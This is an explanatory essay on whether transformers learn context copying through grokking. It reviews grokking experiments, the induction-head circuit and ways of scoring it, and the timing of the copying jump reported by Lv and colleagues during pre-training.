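# Do language models grok to copy? Delayed generalisation and the learning of copying in transformers

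## What it means for a language model to memorise, to copy and to grok

Language models can repeat text from earlier in their input, even a string of random characters that never occurred in their training data. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that this ability appears suddenly, well after the training loss has flattened. They argued that it develops much like "grokking", a form of delayed learning that researchers first described in small networks doing arithmetic.

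Whether the comparison holds depends on what one means by grokking, and on a few facts about how language models train.

### How a language model trains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Lv and colleagues have a vocabulary of 32,000. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, and training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The training loss is the average penalty over many positions:

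$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 (using natural logarithms), and one that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. The loss is an average over all positions in the text, so a skill that matters at only a few of them can improve a lot while the loss barely changes.

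At each training step, the program computes the model's loss on a batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, slightly to reduce that loss. Lv and colleagues used batches of 64 sequences on each of eight processors, with a context of 1,024 tokens, or roughly half a million tokens per step. The token count is the total amount of text processed so far. It rises in proportion to the number of steps as long as the batch size stays the same. Doubling the batch size doubles the token count at any given step, and one of the arguments for grokked copying depends on this difference between steps and tokens.

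Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, usually makes a single pass over the data. The loss on a new batch is therefore close to a test loss, since in most cases the model has not trained on that text before. Over repeated passes, the two losses can diverge. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that made 100 passes over a small corpus. Its loss on unseen text reached its lowest point at pass 16 and then rose for the rest of the run, as the model memorised the corpus. Single-pass training gives this kind of overfitting little chance to develop, although some passages appear on so many web pages that the model still trains on them many times.

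The models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and update these vectors layer by layer. Only attention heads move information between positions. Inside a head, the current position produces a vector called the query, and every position up to and including the current one produces a vector called the key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds information from these positions to the current position, in proportion to their weights. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one earlier token can therefore carry that token forward to the current position. Copying relies on such heads, which researchers call induction heads.

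### Memorising and copying

Any decent language model continues the input "To be, or not to be, that is the" with "question", a word that does not appear in the input. The model has memorised the line, meaning that its weights store the association because the line occurred many times in the training data. Memorising is also called in-weights learning.

Suppose the input is a long run of random characters. A random prefix appears in the middle, followed by "ba717e", and the same prefix appears again at the very end. The correct continuation is "ba717e", as in an example from Lv and colleagues. Memorised text does not help here, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the prefix and reproduce what followed it. This is context copying, the simplest form of in-context learning, which means doing a task using information in the input without changing the weights.

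We can distinguish copying from answering from the weights by editing the input. If we replace "ba717e" with "c04d2f", a model that copies changes its answer to match, while a model that answers from its weights does not. The line from *Hamlet* is a poor test of copying because, if the full line appears earlier in the input, either method produces "question".

Training puts the procedure for copying in the model's weights, but the weights don't contain the particular string being copied. So if a model groks copying, it should first get the training strings right by rote, and only later learn the general procedure of finding the earlier match and reproducing what came next.

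### The original grokking experiments

The verb "to grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means roughly to understand completely. Power, Burda and colleagues brought it into machine learning in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of binary operations such as division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each equation was a short sequence of tokens, and each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network could learn the properties of the symbols only from how they combined.

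For each run, Power and colleagues trained the network on a random share of the equations and held back the rest for validation. Division modulo 97 yields 9,312 equations, and the best-known run trained repeatedly on half of them. Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations hardly moved until about step 100,000, and the loss on them got worse for most of that time. Held-out accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned its half of the table by rote and would never learn anything else.

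In a variant of the experiment, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, so that no simple rule could account for them. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so a perfect training score in this setting is little evidence that a network has learned a rule.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the share of the table used for training. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that around a share of 25–30%, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained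 a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. With 30% of the pairs, it fitted the training set early and generalised after about 10,000 passes over the data. With 60% or more it generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. They speculate that storing examples one by one requires a more complex solution as the number of examples grows, while a rule is equally complex however large the table is. On this account, memorising is simpler when there is very little data, the rule is simpler from the start when there is a lot, and grokking happens somewhere in between.

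Weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, also has a large effect. In experiments by Power and colleagues, it more than halved the number of training examples needed, compared with most other interventions. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Their analysis of the network's internals showed that a mechanism for computing modular addition grew gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the loss on held-out pairs stayed flat. Held-out performance jumped only afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

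Grokking can happen without weight decay, though, so the definition should not include it. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of their most famous example to show how late generalisation can begin, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without it in a simple mathematical setting.

### Grokking in the strict sense

The word has no agreed definition. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that researchers treat a case as more grokking-like the longer the gap between training and test performance, the closer the training fit to perfect, and the more abrupt the final jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns against using the word for every late improvement in a validation curve. The experiments on arithmetic suggest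 five conditions for grokking in the strict sense:

1. The training set is finite, and the model passes over it many times.
2. The model comes to fit the training set almost perfectly.
3. At that point it performs poorly on held-out examples of the same task.
4. This state persists for a long time, relative to the time it took to fit the training set.
5. Performance on the held-out examples then rises to a high level.

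Abruptness is not on the list, because it depends a good deal on whether one plots accuracy or loss.

The conditions for grokking can be met outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that a linear regression model can overfit early, generalise badly for a long time, and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. They also showed that training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports a clear case in a transformer trained on basic facts and on conclusions drawn by combining them. Its training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on held-out conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%, but it became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps.

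For copying, condition 1 decides whether sudden learning counts as grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a simple form of context copying, in which it had to predict the repeated tokens in random sequences that contained a repeated stretch. When the network trained on only 512 such sequences, it fitted them first and generalised later, which is grokking. When it trained on new random sequences at every step, the loss still fell suddenly, but at the same moment on training and test sequences. So a transformer can learn copying suddenly without grokking it, and it can grok copying in the strict sense only if it has a fixed set of examples to memorise.

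To put a number on the delay one needs a threshold. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, write $A_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{val}}(t)$ for the accuracy at step $t$ on trained and held-out examples, choose an accuracy level $\tau$, and define the lag as

$$\Delta t(\tau) = \min\{t : A_{\text{val}}(t) \ge \tau\} - \min\{t : A_{\text{train}}(t) \ge \tau\}$$

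In Power and colleagues' division run, the lag is close to a million steps if the threshold $\tau$ is near 100%, but closer to 100,000 if $\tau$ is only a little above chance, so a lag means little unless its threshold is also given.

The problem is harder in pre-training because, as Muckatira and colleagues explain, the model trains on next-token prediction over a large corpus, and nobody has divided the examples of any particular ability into training and held-out sets. So it is not obvious what $A_{\text{train}}$ would be for copying in a large language model. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that, as of 2025, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

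### Two weaker notions

Abrupt learning is a long plateau followed by a fast improvement, whether or not the model memorised anything first. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17, using 256 new lists at every step. The loss stayed at a mediocre level for many steps and then dropped quickly to its optimum. Training and test loss were nearly identical throughout, and there was no fixed training set to fit, so the late drop is evidence that the solution was hard to find but not that the model had memorised first. Power and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, when they contrasted their result with an earlier "grok-like" learning curve that they attributed to difficulty of optimisation.

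Late generalisation to unfamiliar input is a separate phenomenon, in which a model that already does well on new examples of the familiar kind much later comes to do well on examples that differ systematically from its training data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. Every training sentence fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", an example from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

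Accuracy on sentences of the unfamiliar kind rose gradually, long after accuracy on the familiar kind had levelled off. If Murty and colleagues had stopped training at that levelling-off point, as is usual, average accuracy on the unfamiliar kind would have been below 40%. They call this late rise "structural grokking" and describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation, which seems too strong. Their scores for the familiar kind come from a validation set, so the models had already learned some rule that carried over to new sentences, even if it was the wrong rule. Condition 3, poor performance on held-out examples of the same task, is therefore not met. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, by contrast, the network grokked held-out conclusions of the familiar kind, but its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test stayed at zero.

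The table below gives an invented learning curve on a copying task for each notion. In the strict case, the model trains on 512 fixed strings. In the abrupt case, every training string is new. In the case of unfamiliar input, the model trains on English passages that contain repeated text, and random strings appear only in the test.

| Notion | Accuracy on | Step 1,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 50,000 |
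|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grokking | the 512 training strings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict grokking | new strings of the same kind | 2% | 2% | 5% | 98% |
| Abrupt learning | new strings, in training and test alike | 2% | 2% | 5% | 98% |
| Late generalisation to unfamiliar input | new English passages | 60% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Late generalisation to unfamiliar input | random strings | 2% | 2% | 5% | 98% |

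The test on new or random strings gives the same results in all three cases, so a researcher cannot tell from those results alone which one occurred. Knowing that the training loss was also flat is not enough to tell them apart, because that loss averages over far more than copying.

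## How a transformer copies text from its context

A small transformer completes a repeated random string using two attention heads in different layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call the second an induction head, a name their group at the AI company Anthropic had introduced the year before. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again.

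### The circuit, position by position

In the string "q 7 b x 2 q", where each character is one token, the right continuation is 7 because 7 came after q the first time.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position almost entirely to the position just before it, and adds information about that earlier token to the current position. The vector at position 2 now encodes both the token there, 7, and the one before it, q.

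| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query at position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | nothing | no |
| 2 | 7 | "q came before" | yes |
| 3 | b | "7 came before" | no |
| 4 | x | "b came before" | no |
| 5 | 2 | "x came before" | no |
| 6 | q | "2 came before" | no |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 forms its query from the current token, q, and its keys from the records in the third column. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there and not to position 1, where the earlier q is. The head then carries the token at position 2 forward and raises the logit of 7, which is the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities.

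Suppose the model outputs the token 7, which takes position 7. The query for this token matches position 3, which records that 7 came before it, and the head promotes b. The same two heads can reproduce a whole string this way, one token at a time.

An induction head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices separately determine what effect the attended token has. Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of the attended token hardly affects where the head attends. Position 2 attracts attention because q came before it, and would do so equally if it held a 9 instead of a 7. Nothing in the circuit is specific to q or 7, so it works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. A model that stored every possible pair in its weights would need a table of about a billion entries for a vocabulary of 32,000.

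In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported a test of this description on two-layer models. His team replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding position recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves perhaps a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

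*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the direct route from a trained two-layer model's first-layer heads to its output, while keeping the second layer's inputs intact. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads affected the answer almost entirely through the information they passed to the second layer.

Transformers can build the circuit in at least one other way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends from the current q to the previous q and copies the earlier q's position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The result is the same, but this version does not need a record of the preceding token.

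### Why one layer is usually not enough

An attention head scores an earlier position using only the vectors at that position and the current one. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 holds the token 7 and perhaps its place in the string, but nothing about the q before it, so a query for q cannot match it. The single-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads.

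They also tried a small change to the architecture, which they call smeared keys. Each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes a blend of the keys at $j$ and at the position before:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the gain from context that they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The circuit requires some way of getting the preceding token into the key, which takes an extra layer in a standard transformer.

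*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can implement the basic induction head, without the feed-forward parts that process each position separately. In this construction, the first layer can use relative position alone, and the second can use similarity of content alone.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit in the other direction. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. For inputs of length $n$, a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if

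$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, $h$ and $m$ can stay constant while $p$ grows like the logarithm of $n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols.

The proof turns the task into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know Alice's $i$-th bit, but Alice does not know $i$ and may send him only one message. Her message must contain at least $k$ bits, because Bob might want any of them.

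Alice's bits go in the even positions of a string, and Bob fills the odd ones. He writes 0 everywhere except just before Alice's $i$-th bit, where he writes a question mark, and he ends the string with another question mark. The token after the first question mark is the bit he wants. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head outputs a weighted average over positions. Alice can compute her share without knowing $i$ and send it to Bob as one vector and one total weight. This takes a number of bits proportional to $mp$ for each head, or $hmp$ for all of them. Bob adds his own share and recovers the bit. So $hmp$ must grow with $k$, which is about half of $n$. The argument fails with a second layer because the vectors at Alice's positions can then contain information about Bob's symbols.

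However, the theorem only describes how $hmp$ must grow with the length of the input. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, far more than the bound requires for an input of 1,024 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out such a model copying at ordinary lengths. One-layer models probably fail in practice more because of what training can find than because of this bound. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and others in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

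### How to measure an induction head

Tracing the circuit through the weights is rarely practical in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The sequence has to be random because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to a word just because it is a plausible continuation.

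The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the correct token. Lv and colleagues use a version of it in their induction score. They feed the model a random block of $s = 100$ tokens twice. Position $s+i-1$ in the second copy holds the same token as position $i-1$ in the first, so an ideal induction head there attends to position $i$. If $a_{j,i}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $i$, the average is

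$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i-1,\,i}$$

(The term for $i=1$ falls just before the second copy begins and is not a real match, but it is only one of 99.)

The other factor measures whether the head copies what it attends to. Multiplying the matrices that lead from an attended token, through the head, to the output logits gives one large matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entries are the amounts by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. Lv and colleagues take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix and compute

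$$EP = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}, \qquad I = \bar{A} \times EP$$

The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, and here each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit. A positive $EP$ therefore means that, on balance, attending to a token makes that token more likely. Both $EP$ and the induction score $I$ lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on the right token at three test positions, and its matrix has the eigenvalues 6, 3, 1, −1 and −1. Then $\bar{A}$ is 0.8, $EP$ is 8/12 or about 0.67, and $I$ is about 0.53. If all the eigenvalues had the opposite sign, $I$ would be about −0.53, because the head would attend to the right token but make it less likely. A head with the original eigenvalues but an average of only 0.01 of its attention on the right token would still copy, but from the wrong places,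 so its $I$ would be about 0.007.

The score misses anything that other layers contribute, because the matrix describes only the direct path from a token, through one head, to the output. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that helped to translate between English, French and German. On random tokens its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score, computed from its effect on the logits, was only 0.20. They suspect that later layers process its output further. A score that multiplies the two factors would rate this head as weak, even though it mostly attends to the right places.

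Attention weights can also mislead. When a head's function doesn't apply to the input, the head often attends to an unimportant token, such as the start-of-text marker. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would carry forward from that token, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. Because of such differences in method, it makes little sense to compare scores from different papers directly.

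### From one token to a whole passage

The string in the table was easy to continue because q had occurred only once before. Consider "k 7 b m 7 x k 7". The last token, 7, has occurred twice before, followed once by b and once by x. A head that matches only one token can't tell which to copy, and would probably split its attention between them. Of the two earlier 7s, only the one followed by b came after k, so the model has to use the k before the current 7 to continue the passage correctly.

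*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) mentions several variants of the formal induction task. Sanford and colleagues use one that breaks such ties by taking the most recent occurrence. Here that would give x, which is the wrong answer for copying the passage.

Ties between matching positions become common when the alphabet is small or the text is long. In 300 random letters, each letter appears about 11 or 12 times. The example "ba717e" in the test by Lv and colleagues looks like a string of hexadecimal digits, of which there are 16. If each digit is one token, a 900-token input contains each digit about 56 times and each pair about 3 or 4 times, so the model would have to match at least three tokens to find its place reliably.

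Errors also accumulate over a long passage. If a model has a 99% chance of copying each token correctly, independently of the others, it reproduces 300 tokens without a mistake only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it succeeds about 74% of the time.

Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that made a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens instead of matching just one. To do this, a model needs a record of several tokens at both the earlier position and the current one, so that it can match "k, then 7" at one with "k, then 7" at the other. In principle, matching more tokens does not require more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

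Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, built such a copier by hand and compared it with what transformers learn. Their construction has two layers. In the first, some heads can see only the last few positions, and they combine the most recent $n$ tokens (an $n$-gram) into a kind of fingerprint. In the second, a head with no such restriction finds the earlier position with the same fingerprint, and the model outputs the token that came next. This works unless the same $n$-gram occurs twice in the string. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols,

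$$P(\text{some } n\text{-gram repeats}) < L^2 D^{-n}$$

For a string of 300 letters drawn from an alphabet of 26, the bound is about 0.20 for $n = 4$ and about 0.008 for $n = 5$. Each further token in the match divides the bound by 26. The required dimension grows only in proportion to $n \log D$, so a small transformer can, in principle, copy very long random strings.

Trained transformers seem to do something similar. Jelassi and colleagues trained one to copy random strings of letters, then tested it on strings into which they had inserted a repeated $n$-gram, usually followed by a different letter each time. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, which began to fall at five. The overall pattern of errors was close to that of an ideal program that matches five letters. This fits the bound rather well, since five is the first length at which accidental repeats become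 rare in strings of 300 letters.

### Copying with a fixed amount of memory

A transformer can access all of the earlier text when it copies. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and state space models such as Mamba, instead read the text one token at a time and compress it into a fixed-size state.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that such a model cannot copy random strings that contain more information than its state can hold. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the probability of an error on random strings of length $L$ is greater than

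$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

There are $D^L$ possible strings, and any two that lead to the same state must produce the same output. This limit is fairly generous in practice. By one estimate, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Jelassi and colleagues found a difference far below that limit in their experiments. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM of about 40 million, to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer training examples than the best fixed-state model, and the LSTM did not learn the task at this length. Every batch contained new random strings, so none of the models had a fixed training set to memorise. The researchers warn that the sharp rises in their accuracy curves come partly from a logarithmic axis and from counting a string as correct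 only if every letter is right, since accuracy per letter rose more smoothly.

They then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The fixed-state models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they represented position. The best transformer used the same position scheme as the hand-built construction and was still nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens.

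A variant of the task makes it clearer that the fixed-state models lack the memory to hold a long string. They did badly on strings longer than those in training when the $n$-gram to look up came after the string, because they would have had to store the whole string. With the $n$-gram placed first, they could ignore all the text that did not match, and they handled longer strings perfectly.

The difference also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Given two copies of a natural passage and the first word of a third, the smallest Pythia transformer (410 million parameters) completed the passage far more accurately than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Both kinds of model did worse when the words were in random order, and the largest Mamba failed completely at 300 tokens. Yet the Mamba models, despite being much worse at copying, had a slightly lower average loss than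 Pythia models of similar size.

These results date from 2024 and concern the Mamba models of that time. They do not apply to the many newer designs that combine a fixed-size state with some attention layers, as Jelassi and colleagues recommended.

### Copying words and meanings

People can copy a sentence in a language they understand without going token by token. Large language models apparently also have a second method, which copies whole words. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that do this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

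Feucht and colleagues gave a model a list of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The list then appeared a second time, and the model had to produce the word again. They took the output of a single head at the end of the second list and inserted it into another run with different earlier text. If this raised the probability of "w", the head had been carrying the next token. In some cases it raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, which suggests that the head had been carrying the word as a unit. The effect on the token after next was at most a third as large when random tokens replaced the word, so these heads do not simply copy several tokens at once.

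The best heads of each kind overlapped little. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as expected. Concept induction heads, as Feucht and colleagues call the other kind, tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store information about the whole word.

To see what each kind of head does, they disabled them by replacing their outputs with averages over unrelated text. With the token heads disabled, Llama-2 could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy lists of English words with either kind disabled, because it could copy them by either method. The separation was similar in Llama-3 and OLMo-2, and less clear in Pythia.

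With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence that the intact model had copied word for word. In the same condition, Llama-3 rewrote a short Python loop as a single-line expression that produces the same list. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

Meaningful text is therefore a poor test of token-level copying, even when the model cannot have memorised it. Lv and colleagues avoid this problem by using random strings. However, a late improvement on random strings is evidence about only one of the two methods, and a model might have learned to copy ordinary words much earlier.

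### Starting a passage and continuing it

A single act of recall may also involve more than one mechanism. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on inputs that mix pieces of several number sequences. Each piece opens with a label that identifies its sequence, and the labels are random in each new example. Within a sequence, a fixed but unknown rotation turns each list of five numbers into the next. When a label reappears, the model has to resume that sequence where it broke off.

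For the first prediction after the label, the model can rely only on the label. From the second prediction onwards, it could also identify the sequence from the numbers it has just seen. When Daniels and colleagues replaced the correct label with the label of a different sequence, the first prediction became badly wrong, but the later ones hardly changed.

They also made every sequence pass through the same five numbers when it resumed, so the label identified which sequence was continuing but those numbers did not. The model still made poor predictions from the second step on. It had learned to use labels to start a sequence but could not use them well to continue one.

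Next they searched the network for the smallest set of connections that could make each prediction. They found 200 connections for the first and 40 for the second, out of 32,936, with none in common, though the search used only one arrangement of test sequences. The task also differs from verbatim copying because the model has to apply a rotation to what it recalls.

A test on a full-size language model, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. Daniels and colleagues gave it two examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the answer improved suddenly during training, whereas accuracy on the second was higher and improved more gradually. With the labels "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap between the two tokens disappeared. The model could already translate before the sudden improvement, but could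 not infer from the examples that it should.

If verbatim copying divides in a similar way, the test used by Lv and colleagues probably measures how well a model continues a passage more than how it would find one from a label or an instruction. Each input ends with a 12-token prefix, so the first token the model must produce already continues a match.

### A dedicated output for copying

In an ordinary transformer, the induction head can only pass information about the right token to later layers, and the final output layer must then turn that information into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, argue that this step makes copying harder to learn than it needs to be. They add a second output, the copy-paste head, which points directly at positions in the earlier text.

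The new head forms a query at the current position and compares it with keys for all positions so far. The probability $p_{CP}(v)$ of a token $v$ is the total attention on positions that hold $v$. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{LM}(v) + \lambda\,p_{CP}(v)$$

The model computes the weight $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, separately at each position. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the copy-paste head puts 95% of its attention on positions that hold 7, the probability of 7 is at least 0.855, even if the ordinary output gives it almost none. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, with no separate signal about when or what to copy.

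The output layer may be a bottleneck because it connects small vectors to a large vocabulary. In a model with 135 million parameters, the vectors have 576 numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The error signal has to pass back through this layer during training, and Godey and Artzi found that it lost more than 99% of its magnitude there. They also trained models of this size on a very simple copying task, in which each sequence repeats a single random symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. The version with the copy-paste head solved the task at every vocabulary size.

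Two controls support this explanation. Most of the benefit vanished when they stopped the training signal from flowing back through the new head, and models that read single bytes, with only 257 possible symbols, gained nothing from the head. Lv and colleagues' models also have a narrow output, with vectors of 768 numbers for 32,000 tokens. This might have slowed copying there too, but that is a guess.

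Godey and Artzi then compared copying ability with the number of induction heads in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used random sequences that repeat once, and counted a head as an induction head if its average attention to the correct token was above 0.3. When the sequence was 64 tokens long, for a total of 128 with the repeat, the models with a copy-paste head had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

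Yet the models with fewer induction heads copied better. Those with full attention, or a mixture of full and local attention, predicted the second half of the sequence almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer. At a length of 2,048, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, which is higher than the 10.8 it would have had by spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

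The count includes only the attention heads in the body of the model. It omits the copy-paste head, which does much of the copying those heads would otherwise do. Among ordinary transformers of the same design, having more induction heads may still correlate with better copying. But a count of induction heads doesn't measure copying ability, which can only be determined by testing the model on copying tasks.

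## The late jump in copying accuracy during pre-training

Lv and colleagues posted their paper in September 2024 and revised it in February 2025 for NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They studied when a language model learns to copy from its context during ordinary pre-training, and whether the training loss reflects this change. Their models learned to copy late, after the loss had flattened. This timing is their first argument that copying develops like grokking.

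### The model and the test

The experiments used a small model based on the design of Llama, Meta's family of open language models. It had 162 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The training text was a 40-billion-token subset of RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and articles. Training ran for 40 billion tokens, so the model made about one pass over the text. Most of the results are averages over three models with different random seeds.

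Each test input starts with 50 consecutive random strings, with an average length of 18 tokens. No two strings share the same 12-token prefix or the same 6-token suffix. One of the prefixes is then repeated, and the model has to continue with the suffix that followed it before. The whole input is about 912 tokens long, which just fits into the model's context of 1,024. The test set has 500 samples.

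Lv and colleagues test the models on every fifth string. The suffix to be copied lies about 18 tokens back for the last string and more than 800 tokens back for the fifth. They report only the average over these positions, so we can't tell whether the models learned to copy from nearby first and from far away later.

A model that guessed six tokens at random would almost never be right. A model that picked one of the 50 strings at random and copied its suffix would be right 2% of the time, so it has to identify the correct string to do much better than that.

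The right place to copy from is harder to find when the random tokens come from a smaller set. If they came from the whole vocabulary of 32,000, the last token of the prefix would have only about a 3% chance of appearing elsewhere in the input by accident, so an induction head that matches a single token would nearly always be enough. If they are hexadecimal digits, as the printed example suggests, the model has to match several tokens in a row, which might well take longer to learn.

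### When the jump comes

Each step covers 64 × 8 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens, which lets us convert the reported token counts into steps.

| Tokens processed | Steps (calculated) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | about 9,500 | the training loss levels off |
| 10 billion | about 19,100 | copying accuracy has been low up to this point |
| 15 billion | about 28,600 | copying accuracy surges |
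| 40 billion | about 76,300 | training ends |

If Lv and colleagues had stopped training at 10 billion tokens because the loss was flat, their model would have predicted ordinary text about as well as the fully trained one, but it would mostly have failed to repeat a random string from its input.

The jump comes after about three times as much training as the loss took to level off, which is a short delay for grokking. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network took about a thousand times as long to generalise as to fit its training set, and in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* the factor was about 50. The reported times are all multiples of 5 billion tokens, or about 9,500 steps, so the "sudden" jump could have taken a few hundred steps or several thousand.

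In their comparison of batch sizes, Lv and colleagues say that basic copying ability develops after around 38,000 steps. With the standard batch size, that would be 19.9 billion tokens, which doesn't fit the timing of 15 billion. Perhaps they meant a higher level of accuracy here.

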